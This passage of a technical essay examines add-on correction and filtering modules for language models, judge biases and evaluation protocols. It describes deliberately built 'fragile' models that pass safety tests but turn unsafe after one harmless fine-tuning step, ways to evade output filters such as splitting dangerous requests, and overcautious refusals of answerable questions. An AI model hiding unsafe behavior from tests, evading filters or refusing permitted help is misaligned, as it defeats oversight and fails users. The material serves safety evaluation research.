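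*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that larger panels, agreement statistics and swapping the order of answers do not remove biases that model judges share. Its model judges' ratings of a text's verbosity correlated at 0.87 with its raw length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. These ratings measure perceived verbosity, not approval, but they suggest that model judges rely on length where people also consider whether the words are needed.

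Judges differ in what they reward. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the models preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Claude and GPT-4o penalized filler but rewarded more complete answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found length bias in three of the four judges it tested, but not in the fourth, a Skywork judge. Two of IBM's three reward models came from the Skywork series, which might explain some of the difference between the panels. The same paper warns that good average agreement with people can hide a judge's peculiarities. This also limits how much a few matching averages can establish about GPT-4's judgments of Aligner.

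Self-preference is harder to measure because a model may prefer its own answer when that answer really is better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this in a medical setting by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank other judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than the others did. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names does little to prevent it.

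*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labeling an answer as the judge's own or as another model's can bias verdicts in both directions. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies preferences for a whole model family, using judges that never score their own answers, and notes that a real difference in quality can look like bias. *Judging the Judges* found that self-preference varies between models. The size of the effect depends on the judge and on how researchers measure it, so a developer can't subtract a standard correction from a published gain.

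Rough estimates of judge bias are still useful when reading older papers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* puts the effect of answer order at 5–15%, of length at 10–20%, and of self-preference at 10–25%. It also lists judges' preference for a confident tone, even when the content is wrong. A judge that picks one kind of answer in 60% of otherwise even pairs produces a net win rate of 20 points, about the same as Aligner's average gain in helpfulness.

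Li and colleagues tested several ways to reduce GPT-4's bias toward models trained on its output. Using human-labeled comparisons, they measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favored the related model than wrongly rejected it. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced this difference from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Adding instructions to the prompt left it nearly unchanged at 18.3, and another calibration method raised it to 20.7.

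### A protocol for testing a module

A product test should start with upstream models that a developer would deploy, which for most products are current instruction-tuned models. At least one should come from a family that was not used to train the module. Results from Ngweta and colleagues show how much the baseline matters. On synthetic questions, their best correctors' versions of answers from the pretrained-only Llama-2-70B beat the uncorrected originals in 83% of comparisons, but beat answers from the chat version of Llama-2-70B in only 67%. Neither figure measures how the correctors would affect the chat version's own answers, which most developers would need to know.

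The upstream model alone is only one of the systems to compare with. Each of the others tests a different explanation for the gain:

| Compare the composed system with | To find out whether |
|---|---|
| The upstream model with a good system prompt | a fixed instruction would do the same job |
| The upstream model given equal compute | extra samples, reasoning or self-revision would help as much |
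| The module's own model answering alone | the upstream model's draft contributes anything |
| A module that only lengthens or rephrases answers | the judge is rewarding length or style |

An equal-compute comparison needs a different baseline for each pair of models, because a 7-billion-parameter corrector adds roughly a tenth to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter upstream model but doubles that of a 7-billion-parameter one. In a roughly equal-compute comparison by Ji and colleagues, Llama2-7B-Chat with the 7-billion-parameter Aligner (14 billion parameters in all) did better than Llama2-13B-Chat alone. Llama2-13B-Chat with a 13-billion-parameter Aligner did slightly worse than Llama2-70B-Chat. For a closed model, whose size is unknown, a developer can match price and delay instead.

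Running the module's own model alone takes little compute and often leads to a different conclusion. For example, the small summarizer of Vernikos and colleagues did slightly better without the large model's drafts. The test is equally useful when the module is a current chat model with a correction prompt. If the small model answers as well alone, the developer can drop the expensive upstream model.

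The test requests should include harmless ones in roughly the proportion that the product receives. Suppose a module's net win rate is +60 points on harmful requests and −2 points on harmless ones. If 1% of requests are harmful, the net win rate over all traffic is 0.01 × 60 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.4 points. The module may still be worthwhile if the harm it prevents is serious, but a test with only harmful requests would miss the loss on harmless ones. Detecting such a small loss takes a large sample. For example, 1,000 comparisons on harmless requests give a standard error of about 1 point if 90% are ties.

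The judge should come from a different model family than the upstream model, the module and any model that wrote the module's training data. It should compare each pair of answers in both orders, with ties allowed. A second judge from another family will show how much the result depends on the first. If an answer can be checked against a known solution or with a test program, that check should replace the judge.

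Researchers should report wins, ties and losses for every upstream model and test set, along with answer lengths. They can then average across models, but they shouldn't mix empathy with safety or include models from the training data without saying so. If the module has a gate, they should include every request in the figures, count unchanged answers as ties, and count missed harmful answers separately. Developers can then estimate the effect on their own traffic.

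Human raters should judge a random sample of comparisons for each upstream model, plus extra cases where the judge models disagree or the answer's length changed a lot. The raters shouldn't see which system wrote an answer or what the judge models decided. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of a net win rate is at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to confirm a gain of 20 points but not one of 5. For medical, legal or similar advice, some raters need to be specialists, because a corrector can make a wrong answer kinder and clearer without making it right.

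## Whether gains carry over to other and stronger models

Developers often replace their upstream model, usually with a stronger one, and a module's published gain is useful to them only if it carries over to the new model. The gain may shrink for two reasons. The module may have learned patterns specific to the models whose answers it was trained on, and so help other models little. Or it may work on any model but help stronger ones less, because their answers leave less to improve. A test on a newer model usually mixes the two effects, because the new model is both stronger and different from those the module was trained on.

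Aligner provides some evidence that gains carry over to models not seen in training. It was trained only on answers from open-weight models, yet it also improved answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2. The evidence on stronger models is less encouraging, at least for tasks with right and wrong answers.

### Prompt optimization on DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Huawei, tested this question directly in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization* by applying EvoPrompt, ProTeGi and BPO to two large models. EvoPrompt and ProTeGi searched for a better prompt for each task over four rounds, while BPO's released rewriter ran for five. The four tasks were rating the sentiment of film reviews on a five-level scale (SST-5), sorting news by topic (AG's News), summarizing chats (SAMSum) and simplifying sentences (ASSET). They scored the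 first two by accuracy and the other two by how well the output matched reference answers.

| | SST-5 | AG's News | SAMSum | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, EvoPrompt | 56.0 → 56.6 | 83.6 → 84.8 | 34.4 → 35.4 | 45.3 → 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3, ProTeGi | 56.0 → 56.4 | 84.0 → 85.8 | 33.9 → 33.7 | 46.4 → 46.9 |
| DeepSeek V3, BPO | 56.0 → 56.4 | 84.6 → 83.8 | 33.9 → 34.1 | 45.3 → 45.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, EvoPrompt | 56.4 → 56.8 | 82.4 → 85.4 | 37.2 → 38.5 | 45.4 → 47.6 |
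| Gemini 2.0 Flash, ProTeGi | 55.6 → 56.2 | 82.5 → 83.5 | 37.2 → 37.6 | 44.6 → 46.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, BPO | 57.6 → 58.2 | 82.8 → 82.2 | 37.2 → 36.9 | 44.2 → 44.4 |

The average gain per task was between 0.8% and 1.1% on DeepSeek V3 and between 0.9% and 2.8% on Gemini. These are relative percentages, so the rise from 56.0 to 56.6 counts as 1.1%, although it is only three more correct answers out of 500. Gemini's score on SST-5 before any optimization varied by 2 points between runs, more than three times the largest gain on that task.

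BPO did worst, with an average relative gain over the four tasks of about 0.4% on DeepSeek and zero on Gemini. It lowered accuracy on news classification for both models, though only by four articles in 500 for DeepSeek and three for Gemini. BPO became known for its results on open-ended requests, where a judge can reward a fuller answer, but an instruction to sort news into four topics leaves little for it to add.

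To test whether model size was responsible, Zhou and colleagues ran EvoPrompt on Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gain on SST-5 fell from 12% for the smallest model to 5.9% for the largest. It was 1.1% for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They suggest that small models benefit from hints that large ones don't need. For example, the optimized prompts for AG's News mention that the text is a news article, which a large model can presumably infer without being told.

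The trend within the Qwen series is good evidence, but the last step to DeepSeek V3 also changes the developer and the training, and the study includes no model between 72 and 671 billion parameters. Relative percentages also exaggerate the decline if the small models started from lower scores. The study used only ordinary English language tasks, with no safety tests or reasoning models, so it doesn't show whether a rewriter would make a strong model's answers less harmful.

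### Other tests of prompts on newer models

Later results show no single pattern. *P3* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combined an optimized system prompt with a learned supplement to each request, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the answering model during development. It raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 3 for the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo, but also by 16 for Qwen2-72B, which was not used in development. On Arena-Hard, BPO again lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen2-72B, but it left GPT-4 Turbo's unchanged and raised Llama-3-70B's by 4 points, so its effect did not track model strength.

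Reasoning models have produced contradictory results as well. In *ORThought* (2025), a structured prompting method for logistics problems raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 12.3 points but raised that of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, by only about 3. *PromptFlow* (2025) found the opposite on two language tasks, where the reasoning model QwQ-32B gained more from optimized prompts than Qwen-Max did. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) lists conflicting earlier studies. One found that gains from better prompts grew with model size, and another found that asking for step-by-step reasoning did almost nothing for models that already reason.

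*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested six prompt optimizers on eight models using chess puzzles. Four models improved significantly with at least one optimizer. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising 7.6 points from 26%. The weakest model, GPT-4o Mini, and the two strongest, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor, did not improve significantly. One optimizer, which adds worked examples to the prompt, lowered Luna's accuracy from 31.7% to 23.2%.

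Lesort and colleagues then took the best prompt for each of seven models and used it unchanged on the others. Of 49 such transfers, 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. The prompt from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest gain on its own model but made five of the seven others worse. A prompt developed for Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models, helped all seven others, and it improved DeepSeek V4 Pro more than any optimizer had when run on DeepSeek itself. So a prompt's success on one model does not reliably predict its success on another, whichever model is stronger. These were fixed prompts for a single task, and a rewriter that adapts to each request might transfer better.

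### What Aligner did for accuracy

Correctors show a clearer decline, but mainly in mathematics. Ji and colleagues tested Aligner on MATH, MMLU, TruthfulQA and the programming test HumanEval. The table gives the percentage changes with the 7-billion-parameter Aligner.

| Upstream model | MATH | MMLU | HumanEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +0.11 | +0.72 | +1.89 | −1.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.37 | +0.97 | +1.87 | 0.0 |
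| Claude 2 | +0.28 | +1.25 | +1.65 | +2.0 |
| Beaver-7B | +8.13 | +2.27 | +5.41 | +10.3 |
| Alpaca-7B | +9.44 | +2.32 | +4.67 | +11.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | +6.69 | +3.28 | +3.43 | +2.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | +7.39 | +3.76 | +3.89 | +2.7 |
| Vicuna-33B | +4.35 | +3.43 | +2.63 | +3.2 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | +12.83 | +1.24 | +2.52 | +1.5 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | +11.47 | +0.92 | +1.99 | +1.7 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +2.36 | +0.91 | +2.68 | +9.1 |

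The gains on MATH, MMLU and HumanEval are probably relative too, because HumanEval has 164 problems and no whole number of them makes 1.89 percentage points. If Llama2-7B-Chat solved 4% of the MATH problems on its own, a relative gain of 12.83% would be half a percentage point. If GPT-4 solved 40%, its gain would be 0.04 points. On these assumptions, the gain is still smaller for GPT-4, but the drop is closer to tenfold than to the hundredfold in the table, and even Llama2-7B-Chat's gain is very small.

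Results on TruthfulQA are less regular. Llama2-70B-Chat gained far more than the two smaller Llama2-Chat models. GPT-4's score fell by 1.2%, or roughly ten of the 817 questions. That drop could be chance, but the other two sizes of Aligner also lowered GPT-4's score slightly.

Yet the same corrector raised GPT-4's harmlessness by a net 26.9 points, more than its average across all eleven models. This fits Ngweta and colleagues' distinction between style and content: a small corrector can change how a strong model writes and when it refuses, but can't add knowledge it lacks. Ji and colleagues offer some support for this. They found that some GPT-4 refusals scored low on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that Aligner improved them by adding information. When they fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Alpaca model on corrections from the 13-billion-parameter Aligner, harmlessness rose by 61.6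 points and helpfulness by 8.2. They point out that safety is easier to improve because declining to answer is often enough.

The contrast between the harmlessness and math gains is weaker than it looks, because the tests differ in kind. A corrected refusal can win a comparison by being slightly kinder, while a math answer has to go from wrong to right. Harmlessness gains also varied for reasons that have little to do with model strength, since GPT-3.5 and Llama2-70B-Chat gained far less than GPT-4. The gains seem to depend on how a particular model handles harmful requests. GPT-4's behavior in 2023 is no guide to that of a 2026 flagship, so its large gain is little help in predicting what the same corrector would do now.

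### Whether a weak corrector can help a strong model

The case for small correctors rests on the idea that editing is easier than answering. Ji and colleagues argue that Aligner needs much less capacity because it starts from an existing answer and can focus on human values instead of working out how to answer the question. A copy editor can similarly improve a physicist's article, but one who doesn't understand the physics may cut a qualification that a sentence needs to be true.

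A simple formula shows when the damage outweighs the repairs. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) derives it for models that revise yes-or-no decisions, and it applies to correctors as well. Let $a$ be the share of the upstream model's answers that are right, $b$ the share of wrong answers that the corrector makes right, and $h$ the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Accuracy then changes by

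$$(1-a)\,b - a\,h,$$

which is positive only if $b/h > a/(1-a)$. At 90% accuracy, the corrector has to repair wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 98%, the ratio is 49.

The same corrector can help a weak model and harm a stronger one. For example, a hypothetical corrector that repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones would add 6.8 points to a model with 60% accuracy and 0.2 points to one with 90%. It would lower accuracy by 0.9 points on a model with 95%.

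In practice the repair rate is likely to fall too, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's solutions. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easier to spot, while strong ones tend to carry an early mistake through an otherwise coherent argument. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar result for very difficult mathematics, where Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the errors in answers from stronger models. If the made-up corrector's repair rate fell by the same factor, from 20% to 5%, the corrector would lower the accuracy of a model that starts at 90% by 1.3 points.

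A module can also damage an answer it can't follow. The checkers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so their own mistakes could lead them to reject correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. But most correct solutions from strong models passed, so missed errors are the bigger problem for a checker that only accepts or rejects.

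A reviewer that writes the final answer can fail by deferring to the draft. In one experiment in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), two models of similar size but very different ability, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B, reviewed each other's answers to 1,000 MATH questions. Working alone, Ministral, the weaker model, had solved 22 problems that Qwen got wrong. After reading Qwen's answers, it kept none of those 22 solutions and in 20 cases adopted Qwen's wrong answer. Qwen solved 783 problems alone but only 743 after reviewing Ministral's drafts. A strong module may therefore do better without a weak model's draft, and a weak module may discard its own correct answers to the few problems that the strong model gets wrong.

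Models often fail to fix an answer even when told it is wrong. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) describes a test in which models were told whether their first answers to four-choice questions were right. Picking at random among the other three options would fix a third of the errors. The Llama and Mistral models fixed about 17%, GPT-4o 33% and DeepSeek-R1 41%. When told that an answer was right, the models kept it at least 97% of the time. These models were revising their own answers, so the results apply only indirectly to a separate corrector. They suggest that an accurate gate would prevent most of the damage to correct answers but couldn't make a weak corrector good at fixing wrong ones.

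Nearly all this evidence concerns questions with a right answer. Removing an insult or softening a needless rebuke doesn't require mathematical ability, and a 7-billion-parameter model can do it to text it could not have written. The argument for small correctors is therefore strongest for tone and obvious harm, and much weaker for medical or legal advice, where the harm may come from a factual error.

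### Tests on frontier and reasoning models

No one seems to have published a test of a small harmlessness corrector on chat answers from a 2026 flagship model. The closest evidence comes from modules that give advice or correct an agent's plans.

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, trained small open-weight models to write advice for an upstream model on each request. They used reinforcement learning with cheap upstream models, then attached the finished advisors to stronger ones. The clearest decline came in translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, into English:

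| Upstream model | Translation score alone | With the advisor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (used in training) | 33.1 | 45.8 | 12.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 1.6 |

All three models reached roughly the same level with the advisor. The transfer to Claude worked, so the smaller gains probably reflect how much each model had already learned.

On tax calculations, by contrast, the gain was larger for the stronger model. An advisor trained with GPT-4.1 mini raised that model's accuracy from 64.8% to 76.8%, and GPT-5.2's from 67.2% to 85.6%. GPT-5.2 started only slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 mini, so it had almost as many errors left to fix. The test set contained only 25 tax profiles, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Training was necessary, because an untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy to 52.0%.

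Gains in matching personal preferences also carried over well. Asawa and colleagues gave made-up users preferred lengths for film and book reviews and hid these preferences from the upstream model. An advisor trained with GPT-4o mini raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for matching those lengths from 0.43 to 0.84. A more capable model can't guess hidden preferences any better, so a module that supplies them should remain useful as models improve. By contrast, an advisor trained for general mathematics didn't significantly improve even GPT-4o mini's results.

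*AgentBoundary* (2026) describes a trained module that rewrites an agent's intermediate decision before it becomes an action. The agent itself is unchanged and then chooses its next step. With the module, agents completed more legitimate tasks in all ten combinations of model and agent software tested, which included closed and open-weight models. Safety on tasks with a hidden malicious purpose held steady or improved in eight of the ten. This is the best evidence that a correction module for alignment can carry over to varied models. However, the module's designers also built the benchmark, and the module corrects plans rather than the text that a user reads.

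A corrector may help reasoning models less, because they catch some of their own mistakes as they write. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), adding the word "Wait" to DeepSeek-V3's output raised its accuracy from 57% to 90%, close to the 91% of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found only marginal gains from adding self-correction steps to models that already correct themselves. Both results concern reasoning errors. A model can reason correctly and still give a rude or dangerous answer, so neither result shows that a harmlessness corrector would be redundant.

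### What to retest when the upstream model changes

The first test after a change should be the new model without any module. It may already beat the old composed system, in which case the developer can remove the module and save its cost and delay. If not, each module needs its own check on the new model's output:

| Module | What may have changed | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt or rewriter | Instructions that helped the old model may distract the new one | Wins, losses and changes of meaning, with and without the module |
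| Corrector | Fewer answers need repair, and their errors are harder to see | Repairs among bad answers and damage among good ones |
| Gate | Harmful answers are rarer and may be worded differently | Recall, false alarms and the threshold |
| Selector | Samples may be more alike, or may exploit other flaws in the reward model | Quality at several values of $N$, with a separate judge |

A gate's precision can fall when the upstream model writes fewer harmful answers, even if the gate's error rates stay the same. In the earlier example with Llama Guard 4, 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful. If a new upstream model writes only 20 harmful ones, the gate flags about 14 of them along with 1,098 good answers, and its precision falls from 6% to about 1%. For the gate to be worth using, the benefit of repairing one harmful answer would have to outweigh about 80 needless corrections instead of 16.

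Better models also make the corrector harder to evaluate. If 2% of the new model's answers are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 wrong answers, and an estimated repair rate of 20% would have a standard error of 9 percentage points. The developer therefore has to seek out difficult requests and collect the new model's failures. The old model's failures are easier to get, but a corrector that repairs them may miss the new ones. The developer still needs the random sample to measure damage to good answers and to estimate how often each kind of answer occurs.

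The tests should run through the complete product, since a new API may reject or ignore a setting that a module depends on. If the provider keeps the old model available, the developer can send the same requests to both versions, with and without each module. Comparing the four sets of answers for a module separates its effect from that of the new model. A smaller version of the test is worth repeating on a schedule, since the provider's own checks can change too.

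## What a module cannot change in the model beneath it

The developer of an add-on module chooses the rewriter $P$ and the corrector $C$, but the upstream model $\pi$ doesn't change. Users read answers drawn from the composed system $\pi'$, so the upstream model can go on writing insults that no user ever reads. Suppose one upstream model puts an insult in 1% of its answers and another in 30%, and a corrector removes every insult from both. If the answers are otherwise alike, neither users nor evaluators who see only the delivered text can tell the two systems apart. A corrector that ignores the upstream model's draft and writes its own answer makes $\pi'$ independent of $\pi$.

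Prompt modules have more influence on the upstream model because they change the request before the model reasons or writes. A system prompt can therefore change the reasoning as well as the answer. But it does this by changing the input. The model's response to any particular input stays the same, so a request sent without the prompt gets the old behavior.

### What a corrector can add

For a given request, the corrector's output $z$ depends on the upstream model only through that model's answer $y$, so $z$ can't contain more of the model's knowledge than $y$ does. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" contains almost none, because the corrector receives the same words whether or not the upstream model could have answered correctly.

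Suppose a patient with kidney disease asks for the highest safe dose of a painkiller, and a large model refuses to give it even though it could give it correctly. A 7-billion-parameter corrector can make the refusal kinder and suggest asking a pharmacist, but to state the dose it would have to rely on its own, much more limited medical knowledge. A selector couldn't provide the dose either if the large model never generates it.

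Ji and colleagues say that the text Aligner adds to GPT-4's refusals alerts the user to the risks and seriousness of the issue. This is general advice that a small model can provide. Aligner more than tripled the average length of Claude 2's answers, so at least 70% of the corrected text must have come from Aligner, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, even if it copied every word Claude had written. A user who chose the product for Claude's knowledge was mostly reading text written by the smaller model.

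A module can add content missing from the upstream model's response if it makes a further call. It can look up a source, as Microsoft's groundedness correction does with the document it receives, or send the question to another model. It can also ask the upstream model again in different words, which may bring out the missing knowledge if the refusal depended on the wording. The new content is only as good as the source or model that supplies it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers passed flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so users got an answer from Opus and a notice of the switch instead of a refusal.

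### The same model without the module

A corrector acts after the upstream model has finished reasoning. If the model reasons its way to a deceptive answer and the corrector makes the answer honest, the tendency to deceive is still in the weights when the next request arrives. Storing the corrected answer in the conversation history may influence later turns, but only by changing the model's input. Activation steering alters the model's internal processing, but only while it is running, and it needs access to the weights.

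Anyone who calls the upstream model directly gets its original behavior. That could be another customer of the same API, a colleague building an internal tool, or anyone if the weights are public. The product's own users also get the original behavior if the developer has set the application to deliver the uncorrected draft when the corrector takes too long.

Anthropic sells one model as two products, Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic measured misaligned behavior such as deception in the earlier Mythos 5 and expected a similar level in Fable 5 because the model was the same. For the next version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes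 running the standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1, which has the more permissive safeguards. This is sensible because testing Fable would have measured the model and its classifiers together.

The upstream model matters even to people who only use it through a corrector. If one upstream model insults users in 1% of its answers and another in 30%, a corrector that misses one insult in a hundred reduces those rates to 0.01% and 0.3%. Users would hardly notice either rate. But if someone finds a way to get text past the corrector, the rates return to 1% and 30%.

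### Two models that no text test can tell apart

The upstream model's weights can also change when its provider updates it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test based on inputs and outputs, run before a small, harmless update, can establish that the model will still behave well afterwards.

They start from a set $\mathcal{O}$ of forbidden pairs, each made up of a request $x$ and an answer $y$ that the model must not give to it. A model $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ is statically aligned if $f_\theta(x) \neq y$ for every pair in $\mathcal{O}$. To define alignment after an update, they take a set of training examples $\mathcal{V}$ and move the weights one step in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on those examples:

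$$\theta^{\alpha}_{+} = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; \mathcal{V})$$

The model is robustly aligned with respect to $\mathcal{V}$ if it still avoids every forbidden pair after this step, for every step size $\alpha \geq 0$. This definition is lenient in considering only one step, since real fine-tuning takes many, but strict in covering every step size, since a large enough step can break an ordinary model. A broken model's output isn't necessarily forbidden, though.

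The proof uses the fact that different weights can compute the same function. A simple example is a model that multiplies its input by two weights, $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$. One version has $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, and the other has $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. Both return $x$ for every input, so nobody can tell them apart by querying them. After one training step toward the answer 2 for the input 1, with squared loss (half the squared error) and a step size of 0.1, the first model becomes $1.21x$ and the second about $11.01x$.

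Bakman and colleagues do the same with matrices. They write the last layer of a network as a product $W_2 W_1$, then replace $W_1$ with $A^{-1}W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 A$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so the outputs stay the same. After one training step of size $\eta$, however, the output for an input $x_0$ is

$$f^{+}(x_0) = f(x_0) + \eta^2 k f(\bar{x}) - \eta\,\big(k\, W_2 S W_2^\top + a^\top S^{-1} b\big)$$

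Here $f(x) = W_2W_1x$, $S = AA^\top$, $k = \bar{x}^\top x_0$, $a = W_1\bar{x}$, and $b = W_1x_0$, where $\bar{x}$ is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on it. Only the last term, which comes from the update, contains $S$. Bakman and colleagues can choose $A$ to make $f^{+}(x_0)$ equal any number, including a forbidden one.

For every model that would stay aligned after an update, there is another that gives the same answers before the update but a forbidden one afterward. A test based only on answers cannot distinguish the two before the update, even with unlimited questions. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers a model can hide in this way may grow in proportion to the number of hidden parameters.

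The proof assumes that the loss is squared error and that the single training step changes only the last two layers. The model must make some error on the update examples, because otherwise the step would change nothing. To rule out special cases, the proof also assumes that $\bar{x}$ is not at right angles to $x_0$ and that $W_1\bar{x}$ and $W_1x_0$ do not lie along the same line. Bakman and colleagues say that the argument extends to other losses, but it still concerns a simplified network with numerical outputs. It proves only that the bad twin exists, and gives no reason to think that ordinary training would produce one.

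They also built fragile language models on purpose. They trained small Llama and Mistral chat models both to give good answers with their current weights and to give bad answers with the weights they would have after one training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca's instruction data. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, as judged by Llama Guard 3. Each of the last three columns shows the result after a single step on a different set of harmless data.

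| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly (instructions) | GSM8K (math) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 97.5 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fragile | 95.4 | 8.5 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 85.2 | 80.9 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B, fragile | 94.8 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the original, so a developer comparing their answers would have picked the wrong one. Other fragile versions became dishonest or produced information they had seemed to forget. After a step on the Alpaca examples, the fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55% to 6%.

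A step on math problems did much less damage, so the trigger was not universal. The construction failed when the step size was ten times smaller. The resulting Llama gave safe answers to only 54% of the AdvBench requests even before the update. These models also didn't use the exact matrix construction, so a sufficiently thorough test might have exposed them. Bakman and colleagues reply that someone building a fragile model could include the questions from any fixed benchmark in its training. They leave open whether such models arise unintentionally.

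### What this means for a module judged by its text

The theorem does not affect a composed system whose weights all stay fixed. Tests of the delivered text measure the behavior that users get, within the usual limits of sampling. If the provider updates the upstream model, however slightly, earlier results guarantee nothing about the new version. The same applies to the module, so a developer who downloads a corrector, tests it and then fine-tunes it on a few company documents has to test it again.

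Testing only the composed system misses more than Bakman and colleagues describe. Their twins give identical answers until the update. With a corrector attached, two upstream models can behave very differently before any update and still pass the same test, because the corrector hides the difference. A developer should keep the uncorrected drafts and test those too. A rise in the share of bad drafts is an early warning of a problem that may not show in the delivered text.

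The module's weights don't change when the provider updates the upstream model, so it may go on catching unsafe answers, but it can't keep the model from producing more of them. Given 1,000 harmful requests, the fragile Llama from the table would give 46 unsafe answers before the Alpaca step and 915 after it. A gate that catches 69% of unsafe answers, the rate Meta gives for Llama Guard 4, would miss about 14 before that step and 284 after it.

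Tests can also mislead when nothing has been updated, if the requests that cause trouble are rare in the test but common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives lower bounds on the error of any estimate made under these conditions. If such requests make up one in 10,000 test prompts, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, and a sample needs about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. A gate has an advantage because it checks real traffic, where these requests are common, but it still has to recognize the bad answers.

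In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that there are models no efficient external filter can make safe. They acknowledge that the models they constructed may be contrived.

### When changing the text is enough

None of this matters much if harm can come only through the delivered text. Let $h(x, z)$ be the harm done by answer $z$ to request $x$. The expected harm is then

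$$\sum_z \pi'(z \mid x)\, h(x, z),$$

and the upstream model affects it only through $\pi'$. An insult that the corrector removes hurts nobody, and a dangerous instruction that stays on the server helps nobody. For a cooking assistant whose only output is text, a developer could reasonably care about the answers and leave the model's hidden tendencies to its maker.

Anthropic's classifiers are evidence that this can work for serious harms. Anthropic reports that in tests they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks, although the underlying model is very good at them. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those tests. In a separate bug bounty, testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that works across a wide range of requests. The UK's AI Security Institute did make progress toward one in a brief trial,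 and Anthropic thinks that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible.

Leaving the model unchanged can be an advantage. Training the cybersecurity skills out of the weights would have taken them away from defenders as well as attackers. With separate classifiers, Anthropic can lift the restrictions for vetted users and adjust them for everyone else without retraining the model. But the classifiers also send some harmless requests to the weaker model. At launch, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

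The argument holds only if the module checks everything that could cause harm. An agent's tool calls can do damage before a corrector reads the final answer, and an uncorrected draft kept in a log can leak. The formula also scores each answer separately, but an attacker can split a request for a dangerous procedure into twenty harmless-looking questions, and a module that reads one exchange at a time may approve them all. Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

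### Training the upstream model on corrections

Someone with access to the weights can train the upstream model on the corrector's output. The correction then becomes part of that model, so it no longer adds delay, and people who call the model directly get the changed behavior too.

Ji and colleagues tested this on Alpaca-7B and on larger versions built on Llama 2. Each training example contained a request, an original answer and Aligner's correction. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught the model to write the corrected answer, while RLHF and DPO ranked the correction above the original. The table shows net gains in percentage points, averaged over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA.

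| Upstream model and training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, SFT | +14.0 | +63.7 |
| Alpaca-7B, RLHF | −38.9 | +62.6 |
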